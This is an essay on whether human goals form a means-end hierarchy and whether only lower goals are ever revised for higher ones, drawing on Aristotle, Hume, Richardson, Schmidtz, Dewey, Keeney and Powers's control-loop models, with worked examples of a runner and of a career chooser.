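# Is human motivation hierarchical? Whether only lower goals are changed for the sake of higher ones

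## What a hierarchy of goals is

A hierarchy of goals is an arrangement in which a person pursues some goals for the sake of others. Psychologists, philosophers and decision analysts all use the idea. Small aims serve larger ones, and the larger ones serve a few things, or perhaps only one, that the person wants for their own sake. *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)*, a commentary by Dubourg, Chambon and Baumard (2025), defends this view. People who hold it often also think that when a goal has to change, a person alters the lower goal to suit the higher one, never the reverse.

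For example, a woman runs on Tuesday evenings to get fit, and she wants to be fit in order to be healthy. She also loves late dinners with friends, which leave her with less sleep and sometimes fall on a Tuesday.

Each of these is a goal, meaning a state of affairs that a person is disposed to bring about, keep or avoid. A goal need not be exciting, so lacing her shoes is one of the runner's goals too. In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) reserve the word "motive" for things with a pull of their own, such as water when one is thirsty, and point out that picking up a glass can be a goal with almost no pull.

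An instrumental goal, or means, is one that a person wants because she believes it will help bring about another goal. A final goal, or end, is one that she wants at least partly for its own sake. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with someone who wants to give his sister penicillin. He wants this only because he expects the drug to cure her pneumonia, and if he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live does not depend on such a prediction. A final goal can still be outweighed by other goals, as it would be if saving her would somehow destroy the Earth and he let her die and grieved.

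Asking why a person has a goal identifies a higher goal, and asking how she will achieve it identifies a lower one. She might run on Tuesdays to get fit, and want to get fit to be healthy. If she can't say why she wants to be healthy, or says she just wants it, she has reached the top of the chain. Decision analysts use both questions to sort a client's objectives, and psychologists base laddering interviews on "why?"

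Goal B is higher than goal A if the person pursues A for the sake of B. A goal's rank does not depend on how strong, noble or abstract it is. The runner may want dinner far more than she wants to be healthy on a given Tuesday, but that does not make dinner the higher goal. The relation is transitive, so if she runs on Tuesday to get fit and wants to be fit in order to be healthy, health is higher than both the run and fitness. Many pairs of goals have no ranking. She does not eat dinner late for the sake of her health, or look after her health so that she can eat late, so neither goal is higher than the other.

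### Three claims in one picture

The view that human motivation is hierarchical, in its strict form, combines three claims:

- The structure claim: goals form a tree, with one goal at the top, every other goal serving exactly one goal directly above it, and no loops.
- The revision claim: when a person changes one goal for the sake of another, the goal that changes is always the lower one.
- The conflict claim: when two goals conflict, a goal above both settles which gives way.

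The structure claim can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each goal and an arrow from A to B wherever the person pursues A directly for the sake of B. According to the claim, exactly one dot, the top goal, has no arrow leaving it, every other dot has exactly one arrow leaving it, and no trail of arrows returns to its starting point. Mathematicians call this shape a rooted tree. A diagram of *n* goals has *n* − 1 arrows, and each goal has a single route to the top.

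The runner's goals, as described so far, do not form a tree. She has five goals (lacing her shoes, the run, fitness, health, late dinners) and only three arrows, which leaves two goals at the top. A tree would need a sixth goal, say a good life, with arrows to it from both health and the dinners. It matters a lot whether a good life is something she actually pursues or just a name for the sum of the things she pursues.

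Either of the other two conditions can fail without the other. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (Hawkins and Armantalab, 2026) borrows an example from earlier psychological work, in which a person's daily run serves both weight loss and stress management, so the run has two goals directly above it. *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney's article on decision-making in the oil and gas industry, gives a more complex example. Minimizing accidents on a pipeline may save lives, spare the environment and keep the pipeline in service, and keeping it in service in turn cuts repair costs and raises revenue. Goals might also form a loop, as when a person runs to be fit and keeps fit to run well.

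Goals can still be higher or lower than one another when there are several top goals, or when one goal serves several higher ones, as long as the network has no loops. So even if goals don't form a tree, we can ask whether people change only lower goals for the sake of higher ones. Loops are a bigger problem for ranking, because each goal in a loop is both higher and lower than the others.

The three claims are logically independent, as slight changes to the runner's case show. Suppose she runs both for fitness and to calm down, and wants both only for the sake of health. Her goals no longer form a tree, because running now has two goals directly above it. But she may still adjust only her lower goals, and may still resolve every conflict among them according to what best serves her health.

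Goals can form a tree even if the revision claim is false. Suppose a woman runs to get fit, and by "fit" she means strong and supple. After a year she drops strength and suppleness and counts herself fit if she can run ten kilometres, because that standard suits running. Running still serves fitness, and conflicts are still settled in favour of the higher goal, but she has changed the higher goal to suit her means of reaching it. This is an upward revision, which is a change that a person makes to a higher goal because of a lower goal, a desire or a means.

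For the conflict claim, suppose a friend invites her to dinner on a running night. Her goal of living a good life stands above both the run and the dinner, but it is too vague to favour either, so she tosses a coin. She keeps both goals, so there is no revision, upward or downward. If the structure claim is true, any two goals on separate branches of a tree have some goal above them both, but that higher goal may not settle a conflict between them.

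In practice the claims depend on one another more than this suggests. If the runner permanently gives up late dinners for the sake of her health, the revision claim is false when taken literally, because neither goal ranks above the other. Its defender has to use the conflict claim and say that she changed her dinners for the sake of a good life, which ranks above both.

### Other orders that go by the same name

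Psychologists and decision analysts often use "hierarchy" to mean some other ordering, and evidence for one ordering is not necessarily evidence for another.

Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs is the most famous example. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) ranks needs by "pre-potency", or urgency. A starving man wants food before anything else. As the more urgent needs are satisfied, safety comes to dominate, then love, then esteem, then self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. The steps overlap. Maslow imagines an average citizen who is 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 50 per cent in love and 10 per cent in self-actualization at the same time, though he admits the figures are arbitrary.

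Maslow writes that the basic needs are "apparently the only ends in themselves", so food is not a means to love, and all of these needs would be at the top of a means-end hierarchy. Below them he places particular desires, which matter more the more closely they serve a basic need. This means-end order can conflict with his ranking of the needs, which puts esteem above love. In the most common exception he reports, a person seems to care more for esteem than for love, but love is his higher goal, and he seeks esteem as a means to it because he believes that people love the strong and confident.

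Maslow's theory has other problems. Kenrick and colleagues (2010), who revised it, say that Maslow often conflated a motive's evolutionary function, the stage of life at which it develops and its priority in the mind at a given moment. According to Illinois State University's page on Maslow, the theory also has very limited empirical support. Neither point counts for or against the strict hierarchy, which concerns which goals people want for the sake of other goals.

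Abstraction is harder to distinguish from the means-end order because the two so often coincide. Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018), in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, arrange goals on three levels, from doing 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon, to being in good physical shape, to being healthy. On their account, higher goals are more abstract and more important, and lower goals are means to them. Feedback-control models of behaviour, in which a higher goal sets the target for a lower one, also tend to treat higher goals as broader. In the push-ups example, ranking the goals by abstraction, by importance or by which is a means to which gives the same order, but these rankings can differ. Suppose the runner wants to be healthy so that she can dance at her daughter's wedding in June. Health is then the lower goal because it is a means to the dance,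 even though it is much more abstract.

A classification of motives is a different kind of hierarchy. Talevich and colleagues asked people to sort 161 motives by similarity and ran a cluster analysis on the results. The resulting hierarchy has Meaning, Communion and Agency at its broadest level, nine clusters beneath these (including Health and Family), and finer divisions below. They distinguish how similar motives are in meaning from how important they are, which shows how a person will divide limited time and effort. Neither shows which goals a person pursues for the sake of others. The shape of their result doesn't support the structure claim either, because hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of similarity judgments.

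Higher-order desires are desires about one's own desires, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on them. The runner has one if she wishes she enjoyed late dinners less. That wish is of a higher order than her taste for late dinners because it is about that taste, but she does not dine late for the sake of the wish, so it is not a higher goal.

Whole-part breakdowns come from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make hard choices, and its practitioners have been unusually careful to distinguish them from means-end relations. Keeney calls an objective fundamental if it matters in itself and a means objective if it matters only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. He puts whole-part relations in an objectives hierarchy and cause-and-effect relations in a means-ends network. A chapter-by-chapter summary of his book *Value-Focused Thinking* illustrates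 the hierarchy with road safety, where reducing casualties among children is part of reducing casualties among people rather than a method of doing so. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, gives an example that belongs in the network. The phosphorus load of a lake matters because phosphorus leads to eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae and plants in over-fertilized water.

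People build each diagram by asking different questions. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), a blog post, lists four from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "Why is that important?" and "How can this objective be achieved?" trace means and ends. "What do you mean by that?" and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" trace parts and wholes. If someone asks the runner what she means by "healthy", she may say a sound heart, good sleep and working knees. Her answer makes a vague end more definite, which philosophers call specification, rather than naming a means.

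These analysts, who map objectives professionally, draw the parts of a goal as a tree but found a network more natural for means and ends. According to Marttunen and colleagues, Keeney proposed the networks partly to show that several means could often achieve the same end. A tree can show this too, since many goals may share one parent, but it can't show one means serving several ends, as in Keeney's pipeline example.

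Decision analysts also use "end" more loosely than philosophers do. The same summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* describes an environmental agency that might aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or its effects on their health. Each of these can be the end in one decision and a means in a broader one. An "end" in this sense is just the goal at which analysts stop asking why, and it may be many steps removed from anything that somebody wants for its own sake.

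### The trap of definition

Suppose the runner changes her goal from being healthy to merely not being ill, because being healthy would mean giving up her late dinners. This seems to contradict the claim that only lower goals are changed for the sake of higher ones. But a defender can easily reply that if she changed her health goal for the sake of the dinners, the dinners must have been the higher goal all along.

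This reply is flawed because it could be given in every possible case. If "higher" just means "whatever other goals are changed for", the revision claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing about people from it. The conflict claim can also be true by definition, if the "goal above both" is only a name for whatever settled the decision.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* examines a similar move. A philosopher claims that everyone is selfish and cares only about their own states of mind. Someone objects that a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck cannot have been seeking her own future happiness. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. He has replaced a claim about which outcomes people want, which could have been false, with the claim only that people choose the action they attach most importance to, which no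 sacrifice could refute. The switch is easy to miss because the word "value" covers both claims.

We therefore need a way to tell which of two goals is higher without looking at which one eventually changed. The obvious test is which goal the person gives as her reason for the other before the change. If the runner has said for a year that she runs in order to be fit, fitness is higher than running, whatever happens next. A second test is what she would do if one goal stopped serving the other. In the essay, a man on his way out to buy chocolate hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's stock, and he takes his car keys back out of his pocket because he wanted them for the sake of the chocolate. Similarly, running is a means for the runner if she would happily switch to swimming once swimming did more for her fitness, but it has become at least partly an end if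 she would go on running regardless.

These tests are fallible because people cannot list all their own goals. Keeney reports research in which people typically named only half of the objectives relevant to a decision that mattered to them, and the ones they missed were about as important as the ones they named. Maslow thought that basic needs are more often unconscious than conscious. So what a person says is evidence about the order of her goals, but not proof, and she may well have a higher goal that she never mentions. But anyone who proposes such a goal needs evidence for it other than the change it is supposed to explain.

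### What a counterexample has to show

The revision claim is universal, so one good counterexample would refute it, though it would still be a useful rule of thumb if exceptions were rare. Most everyday cases that come to mind are not good counterexamples.

A goal counts as changed only if the aim itself changes. If the runner skips a Tuesday for a dinner, regrets it and runs on Wednesday, she has lapsed, but her goals are the same. Maslow defends his own theory on this ground, saying that he ranks what people want and that they do not always act on it. A goal can also give way to another without any lapse. Maslow describes a man who quits his job rather than lose his self-respect, goes hungry for six months or so, and is then willing to take the job back even if he loses his self-respect by doing so. The man has come to weigh the two needs differently. He may still want self-respect as an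 end while he gives it up, in which case two ends conflict and neither has changed. Signs of a changed aim would be that the person stops counting the old shortfall as a failure, plans by the new standard, and gives a different answer when asked what she is after.

In a counterexample, the higher goal must also change because of the lower goal and not because of new information. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* stresses that the worth of a means depends on beliefs about what leads to what, so when those beliefs change, the means change too. If a doctor tells the runner that running is ruining her knees and she takes up swimming, she has changed a lower goal to suit a higher one. If the doctor tells her that the kind of fitness she is pursuing does nothing for her health, she may well revise her idea of fitness, which is a higher goal than running. But she would be revising it for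 the sake of health, which is higher still, so this isn't a counterexample.

The distinction between new facts and new wants is not perfectly sharp, since a woman who discovers that she loves running has, in a sense, learned a fact about herself. The facts to exclude are those about what leads to what. A new liking is not one of them, because it is the kind of influence from below that, under the revision claim, cannot alter a higher goal.

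Her shift from being strong and supple to being able to run ten kilometres would meet this standard under a few conditions. She must have said beforehand that she ran to be fit, and been ready then to drop running for something that worked better. She must have learned nothing new about what exercise does for the body. She must also keep to the ten-kilometre standard on evenings when she does not feel like running, since otherwise it may be only an excuse for neglecting the old one.

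## Whether ends can be deliberated about

If people can reason only about means, then any goal a person changes by thinking it over is a means, and the revision claim holds for every change made by reasoning. Aristotle and David Hume each gave a famous argument for something close to this premise. Neither argument covers changes that happen without reasoning, as when a taste fades.

### Aristotle on chains of goals

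Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the observation that every art and every action seems to aim at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship and strategy at victory. Some of these aims serve others, as when a bridle-maker works for riders and the cavalry rides for a general. On a common reading, he then argues as follows:

1. People want some things for the sake of other things.
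2. If they wanted everything for the sake of something else, the chain would go on to infinity, and desire would be empty.
3. Desire is not empty.
4. So people want something for its own sake.
5. So there is one thing that people want for its own sake, and they want everything else for the sake of it.

The second premise leaves out loops. A person has a finite number of goals, so a chain that never stops must eventually return to an earlier goal. To show that every chain stops, Aristotle would have to rule out loops as well as infinite chains.

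The move from "something" to "one thing" is a bigger problem, because even if every chain stops, different chains can stop in different places. In symbols, with S(c, e) for "chain c stops at end e", the argument establishes at most ∀c ∃e S(c, e), while its conclusion is ∃e ∀c S(c, e). The second doesn't follow from the first, just as it doesn't follow from everybody having a mother that one person is everybody's mother. The runner's chain from lacing her shoes stops at health, and her late dinners belong to a separate chain. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) describes the ordinary means-end picture this way, with as many chains of justification as there are final ends.

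Aristotle may not have made this mistake. He says only that if there is an end of this kind, it is the chief good, and later in Book I he allows that there might be several. But if he avoided the mistake, the regress doesn't give him a single top goal, and he needs another argument for one. He argues that people choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, but never choose happiness for the sake of anything else. That would fit a tree, since a goal can be wanted for its own sake and still have another above it. But it is a claim about what people want, which no regress can establish. And if happiness just consists of honour, pleasure, virtue and the rest, it may be only a name for the collection, like the runner's "good life".

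The view that there is a single highest end is still coherent. In *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, Crifasi (1998) defends it against the worry that it would turn ethics into applying a universal rule. He answers that particular circumstances would still affect how a person realized the end, so she would need judgement as much as ever.

### The doctor who does not ask whether to heal

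In Book III, Aristotle argues more directly that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". His premises are roughly these:

1. People deliberate only about what they can bring about themselves and what could go either way. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians.
2. To deliberate is to start from an end and work backwards, asking what would produce it, then what would produce that, until one reaches something one can do now.
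3. Practitioners do exactly this. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade.
4. Deliberation has to stop somewhere, or it would go on to infinity.

The second premise describes a lot of everyday planning well. Aristotle compares this planning to the analysis of a geometrical construction, in which the last step one discovers is the first one carries out. If a person finds that a step is impossible, for example because it requires money they can't get, they give up the search.

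But these premises show only that each piece of deliberation takes some end or other for granted, while the revision claim requires something like a single end that every piece of deliberation takes for granted. Inferring the second from the first is the same mistake as before. A doctor treating a patient takes healing for granted, yet she may once have spent a year deciding whether to become a doctor.

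Many modern scholars think Aristotle meant only the weaker claim. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that he did mean to deny that we deliberate about ends. On her account, his word for deliberation, *bouleuesthai*, covers only choices among options within one's power, and he uses other verbs ("consider", "search", "define") for reflection on what happiness is. She also reads him as ascribing very few ends to human beings as such, only happiness and its constituents, which people have by nature. On this reading, running or buying a dress would be a means from the agent's point of view.

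If Cammack is right, Aristotle did hold that nobody chooses her ultimate end, which supports the view that the highest goal is fixed. But he also left people free to reason about what that end consists in. His claim that the end is fixed rests on a theory of human nature, so someone who doubts the theory has no reason to accept the claim.

### Hume's division of labour

Hume's argument, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, concerns what reasoning can do to a person's motives.

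1. By reasoning, people discover truths, either by demonstration or by tracing causes and effects.
2. A truth moves someone only if it bears on something she already wants or dreads. The news that a train leaves at six has no effect on a person who doesn't care to go anywhere or meet anyone.
3. So reasoning alone never produces a want, and it cannot restrain one either, because only an opposing want can do that.
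4. A want is not a description of anything, so it cannot be false. People call a want unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a false belief about its object or about the means to it.
5. So passions supply ends, and reason finds the means.

Hume's summary, quoted by Cammack, is that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Bertrand Russell said more flatly in 1954 that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends", a line Schmidtz uses as an epigraph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Instrumental Rationality* puts "Humean" in quotation marks when discussing the thesis that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality.

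Followers of Kant reject the second premise, and that dispute is still open, but its outcome hardly matters for the revision claim. Even if Hume is right about everything, it follows only that reason alone does not set or change ends. Ends could still change, and not only for the sake of something higher. A new passion can displace an end that an earlier passion set, and the new passion may well be for something the person took up as a means. Hume leaves more room for upward revision than Aristotle does. His argument allows the runner to fall in love with running and redefine fitness to suit.

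Hume's conclusion is also about reason working *alone*. A person with several passions can reason about how they fit together, and every premise in that reasoning can bear on something she already wants. Henry Richardson builds on this possibility in *Specifying ends* (1994). He concedes a good deal to the Humean, including a form of the view that reasons for action must connect with a person's motives, and says he therefore cannot dismiss his opponent lightly.

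### Vague ends

Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins attacked the idea that practical thinking is mostly a search for means. Wiggins's examples, as Cammack lists them, include an amusing evening, an interesting holiday and a satisfying profession. Someone who wants a satisfying profession usually knows how to apply for jobs but doesn't know what would satisfy him. He is looking for the best specification of his end, and he can't look for means until he has one.

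In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) finds support for the view that ends can be deliberated about in Aristotle's remark that choices reveal character better than actions do. If choices concerned only technique, a self-indulgent man's choices would show only how clever he was. Wiggins thinks they show what the man takes a human being's end to be, and how he has misconceived it.

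Kolnai's position is milder than the title of his paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*, suggests. His examples of ends include buying a dress, an encyclopaedia or a pack of cigarettes, and he places broader "themes" or "interests" behind them. As Cammack points out, this makes his ends equivalent to means to something further, so a defender of the hierarchy could accept all of it.

A more general objection to treating specification as deliberation about ends is that a person can specify an end without deliberating about whether to pursue it. Schmidtz says, for example, that someone can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise. This seems right as far as it goes. Wiggins has shown that thinking about an end often involves something other than finding a means to it, but an end can become more definite without becoming a different end.

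### Ends that have to fit one another

Richardson defines specification as a relation between two ends, or two norms, and distinguishes it from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding means to an end. He argues that specification is possible because the ends people start with are not absolute. Someone who aims to keep her promises has rarely decided to keep them in every conceivable circumstance, so she can add a qualification without contradicting herself.

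Specification would be arbitrary if any qualification would do. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's dissertation, addresses this problem by having the person look for the version of an end that fits best with all her other ends, including those that conflict with it. Her reasons for revising an end can therefore come from ends that are neither above nor below it. Richardson extends the method to ultimate ends, which a person values solely for their own sake.

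Even a purely instrumental theory has to allow that people sometimes revise one end because of another. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who realizes that he cannot both swim in a race and watch a soccer match that is on at the same time, and so gives up one of them. Consistency requires him to drop an end but doesn't determine which. With Richardson's method, he could instead decide that what he wanted was to see the match that day, and watch a recording after the race.

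In *Ultimate ends*, a later chapter of the same book, Richardson uses two invented life stories to answer the sceptic who thinks that philosophers made up ultimate ends and that ordinary people never consider them. He admits that the stories lack detail and trace the conclusions a person might reach more than the uncertain steps by which she would reach them. He also has to deal with a suspicion of circularity, because his characters start out with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. The stories show that people can deliberate in this way about ultimate ends, but how often they do is a question for psychologists.

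### Ends chosen for a reason

Schmidtz accepts the means-end model but still concludes that people can rationally choose final ends. His account depends on what he calls maieutic ends (from the Greek for midwifery), which a person achieves by acquiring other ends. For example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides on surgery, and in time she pursues it for its own sake.

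Schmidtz denies that surgery must then be a means to having a career. He argues that a person's reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. Her teenage wish to settle on a career, by contrast, disappears once she has settled on one, but her commitment to surgery remains. Schmidtz offers himself as another example. He may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he could surely still want to write after retiring.

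So a chain of goals can stop at an end that still has a reason behind it. In the terms used here, the wish for a career is not a *higher* goal than surgery, since Kate does not operate on people for the sake of having a career. Schmidtz can likewise arrange ends in a circle without creating the kind of loop that the structure claim forbids, because at one link people are choosing ends rather than pursuing them. In his fullest model, people survive in order to pursue their final ends, they choose final ends in order to have something to live for, and having something to live for helps them survive.

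Kate's story is weaker evidence against the revision claim, because she fills a gap and no earlier end has to change. Her guitar playing is a closer case, because one final end counts against another. She plays jazz for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and she realizes that it can never satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. A defender could say that a higher goal decides the matter, such as Schmidtz's overarching end of finding something to live for. Schmidtz does suggest comparing possible ends by how much they would give a person to live for, but he also thinks that this need leads Kate to make choices but doesn't guide them the way being a surgeon does. He presents his model as a possibility and doesn't claim that everyone's ends develop like this.

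### Ends and the price of their means

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought it a mistake to judge an end before looking at what it takes to achieve it. When a person acts, she has in mind a forecast of a result, which Dewey called an end-in-view. The means she uses will have other results too, and she will have to live with all of them. So she cannot know whether an end is worth having until she knows roughly what it requires and what else pursuing it will bring about, and she revises her aim as she learns this.

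Dewey borrowed an illustration from Charles Lamb's comic essay about the discovery of roast pork. Villagers first taste it after a house burns down with pigs inside, and they keep burning down houses to get more. Roast pork is an excellent end if it is judged apart from the means. Dewey made a similar complaint about Leon Trotsky, who held that the end of liberating mankind justified the means. He replied that someone who really had that end in view would examine every means likely to achieve it and judge each by its consequences, whereas Trotsky deduced the right means, class struggle, from a supposed law of history.

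A defender of the hierarchy can explain much of this. The villagers also want houses, so burning them conflicts with another of their ends. And if an end serves a higher one, revising it after learning the drawbacks of its means is an ordinary case of changing a lower goal for the sake of a higher one. Dewey's point is harder to explain for final ends. When someone scales back one final end because the means to it would damage her others, she isn't serving a higher goal unless one can be found above them all.

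### Choosing a career, twice

Suppose Miriam, at twenty, wants a good career for its own sake. She thinks a career is good only if it is useful to other people and she advances in it, and that anyone still in her first job at fifty has failed. She also wants, for its own sake, to be close to her family.

On Aristotle's model, she takes the goal of a good career as given and asks how to achieve it. Medicine, law and the civil service would all do, and medicine looks best. To be a doctor she needs a place at medical school. To get one she must pass an examination, which requires chemistry, and there is a chemistry class on Monday. She can enrol today, so she stops deliberating and acts. If she fails chemistry, she turns to the civil service. She can change her mind about medicine, the examination and the class, but her idea of a good career stays the same.

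On Richardson's model she begins with the same ends, but she can revise any of them. "Useful to other people" is too vague to decide between medicine and tax law, so she thinks about the work she admires and decides that she wants to be useful to people she meets face to face, which leaves medicine and teaching. A doctor's training would take her from city to city for years. When she considers this alongside her end of being close to her family, she decides that being close includes living within an hour of them, which rules out medicine and leaves teaching.

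Miriam's next adjustment is harder. A teacher who stays near her home and in the classroom will not be promoted. She knew this at twenty, so she has learned nothing new. But she now cares more about living near her family than about promotion, and she no longer thinks a good career requires it. She now thinks a woman who teaches the same subject in the same school until she is fifty can have had an excellent career.

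Miriam took up teaching in order to be useful. Ten years on, she loves it for its own sake, the kind of change John Stuart Mill described when he wrote about means becoming ends. She moves to a school whose pupils would do just as well without her, which at twenty she would have called a waste of a career. She no longer requires her career to be useful, because what she wants from it now is the teaching itself.

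### When filling in becomes replacing

A defender can answer that Miriam's higher end never changed. She wanted a good career all along, and she gradually found out what a good career was.

To assess this answer, we need a way to tell filling in an end from replacing it. Richardson's definition of specification provides part of one, since it requires that whatever satisfies the specified end also satisfy the original. This requirement is stricter than it looks, as an example from bioethics shows. Furlan describes how widely specification has caught on in that field as a remedy for principles too general to apply. A well-known bioethics textbook specifies respect for a patient's autonomy as following her advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant. But a patient may have changed her mind since she signed the directive, and a doctor could then follow it without respecting her autonomy.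 In that case the doctor would satisfy the new rule but not the original principle, which Richardson's definition does not allow.

When an end is vague, the boundary of *O* is unclear, so the test should look at clear cases. If the person now counts as a success some outcome that she would earlier, given the same facts, have counted as a clear failure, she has replaced at least part of the end. If she has only decided cases that used to be doubtful, or narrowed her aim to some of the old successes, she has filled it in.

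Narrowing can still turn into replacement later, and we can check for this as we did with running and swimming. Suppose teaching near home stopped being useful to anyone. If Miriam would look for other useful work, teaching is still a way of filling in her old end. If she would keep teaching anyway, teaching has replaced that end.

| Change in Miriam's ends | What prompted it | Does a former failure now count as a success? | Result |
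|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work becomes useful work done face to face | Reflection on what she admires | No | Filled in |
| Closeness to family comes to include living nearby | The choice between medicine and teaching | No | Filled in |
| A good career no longer requires promotion | Her wish to live near her family | Yes, the lifelong classroom teacher | Replaced in part |
| A good career no longer has to be useful | Her love of teaching | Yes, the teacher whose pupils don't need her | Replaced in part |

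The defender is therefore right about the first two changes, and probably about most of what Kolnai and Wiggins describe. The runner who swaps strength and suppleness for a ten-kilometre run fails the test, and so does a person who reinterprets a principle until it permits what he already wanted to do.

Miriam's two replacements had different causes. She dropped promotion because of her family, which does not rank above her career, so the defender needs a goal above both, as with the runner's late dinners. The goal could be pleasure, a traditional candidate, or coherence among her ends. But coherence could not have determined which end she changed, since caring less about living near her family would have restored it equally well. Her last change was an upward revision, because an activity she took up to be useful led her to stop requiring usefulness.

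A defender can protect the revision claim by appealing to a vaguer end, but must then give up the conflict claim. If all Miriam had ever wanted was "a good life", with nothing that clearly counted as failing at it, no later choice could show that she had replaced that end. Some people's ends may really be that indefinite, as Kate's was when she wanted a career and had no idea which. But an end that vague leaves conflicts to a coin toss, as the runner's did.

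The test also depends on knowing what the person would have said before the change. At thirty-five Miriam may sincerely but wrongly remember never caring much about promotion, which would make a replacement look like filling in. What she told her friend at twenty is better evidence than her later memory.

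## How a higher goal controls a lower one

When Miriam, at twenty, reasons from her goal of going into medicine down to attending Monday's chemistry class, each goal gives her a reason to adopt the next one down. But this doesn't explain how one goal makes her adopt, adjust or drop another. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this since 1960. In most of them, the higher goal changes the lower one, as the revision claim requires, but several also include a process that changes the highest goals.

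George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described an early mechanism in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Their basic unit is the TOTE, short for test-operate-test-exit. A carpenter tests whether a nail is flush with the board. If it sticks up, he hammers it and tests again. When it is flush, he exits and does something else. Hammering contains two smaller TOTEs, one for lifting the hammer until it is high enough and one for bringing it down until it hits the nail.

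Höchli and colleagues point out that the goal of being healthy has no definite endpoint and that one yoga class does not achieve it. A loop that runs continuously is therefore a better model of this goal than one that exits when the goal is reached.

### Loops that set the targets of other loops

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes such a loop. He trained as a physicist and engineer, and he took the parts of his model from control engineering:

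- The perception is a signal inside the person that tracks some state of affairs, such as the angle of her arm.
- The reference value is the level at which the loop keeps that signal.
- The error is the reference value minus the perception.
- The output is whatever the error drives the person to do, which changes the perception and so shrinks the error.

Powers emphasizes that such a loop controls its input and not its output. A driver on a windy road moves the wheel constantly, but her view of the lane ahead hardly changes. Somebody outside a thermostat sets its reference value by turning the dial, while in an organism internal processes set it. Powers thinks "purpose" is just another name for this value.

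In a paper collected in *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) explains where a reference value comes from by imagining a soldier standing at attention with his arm straight down. A sideways push of one kilogram should swing a limp arm out by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves only one degree, the soldier is probably controlling its position. An officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it moves upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. The loop that holds the arm in place doesn't resist this movement because a second loop changes the first loop's reference value to control the gap between where he is pointing and where he sees the helicopter.

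This example uses made-up numbers and covers only height above the horizon. The helicopter and the arm both start at 40 degrees, and the helicopter suddenly climbs to 60. The higher loop has a reference value of zero for the gap between them, and once a second it moves the arm's reference value by half of the remaining gap. The lower loop is much faster and brings the arm to its new reference value within that second.

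| Second | Gap | New reference value for the arm | Arm's error before it moves | Arm's angle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 50° | 10° | 50° |
| 2 | 10° | 55° | 5° | 55° |
| 3 | 5° | 57.5° | 2.5° | 57.5° |
| 4 | 2.5° | 58.75° | 1.25° | 58.75° |

The arm's reference value changes four times to keep it pointing at the helicopter, while the reference value for the gap stays at zero. If a gust of wind knocks the arm down by six degrees, the lower loop lifts it back before the higher loop has time to change anything.

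In Powers's model, the higher loop's output sets the lower loop's reference value, and the lower loop sends only perceptions upward. The revision claim holds for moment-to-moment control because Powers built the model that way. The model is evidence for the claim only if it matches what people do.

A hierarchical control model matches people's simple movements very well. Richard Marken (1986) asked six volunteers to use two paddles to keep three lines on a screen evenly spaced while a computer disturbed the lines. The model's movements on the same task correlated with theirs at close to 0.99. In a later experiment, Marken and Powers secretly reversed the connection between a handle and the cursor it moved. For about 0.4 seconds, both the person and a one-level model sent the cursor increasingly off course. The person then recovered, but the model did not. To reproduce the recovery, Marken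 and Powers added a second level that reversed the action of the first whenever it detected a runaway error. So a higher level may change how a lower one works as well as what it aims at.

These results are about hands and cursors, but Powers extends the hierarchy up through sequences, relationships and programs to principles and "system concepts", which are something like a person's whole outlook. Most of the goals that people deliberate about belong on the upper levels, where his model is much looser. He added a level for categories provisionally and warned that it might have to be dropped. For programs, which involve reasoning and choosing between branches, he says he doesn't want to try too hard to make the level fit the pattern of the others.

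Powers also proposes a test for whether someone has a particular goal. The experimenter disturbs the supposed goal, without disturbing anything below it, and watches whether the person acts to restore it. This could help because people can't list all their own goals. If the runner buys a skipping rope when the running track closes, then takes up swimming when the rope breaks, she is probably controlling something like fitness, whatever she says her goal is.

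Charles Carver and Michael Scheier brought the upper part of this hierarchy into the psychology of personality, most fully in *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1998). They put goals about who to be, such as being a considerate friend, at the top. Goals about what to do, such as cooking that friend dinner, come next, followed by goals about how to move, such as bringing a knife down on an onion. Each level supplies reference values for the one below. The example from Höchli and colleagues, in which push-ups serve fitness and fitness serves health, follows a similar pattern.

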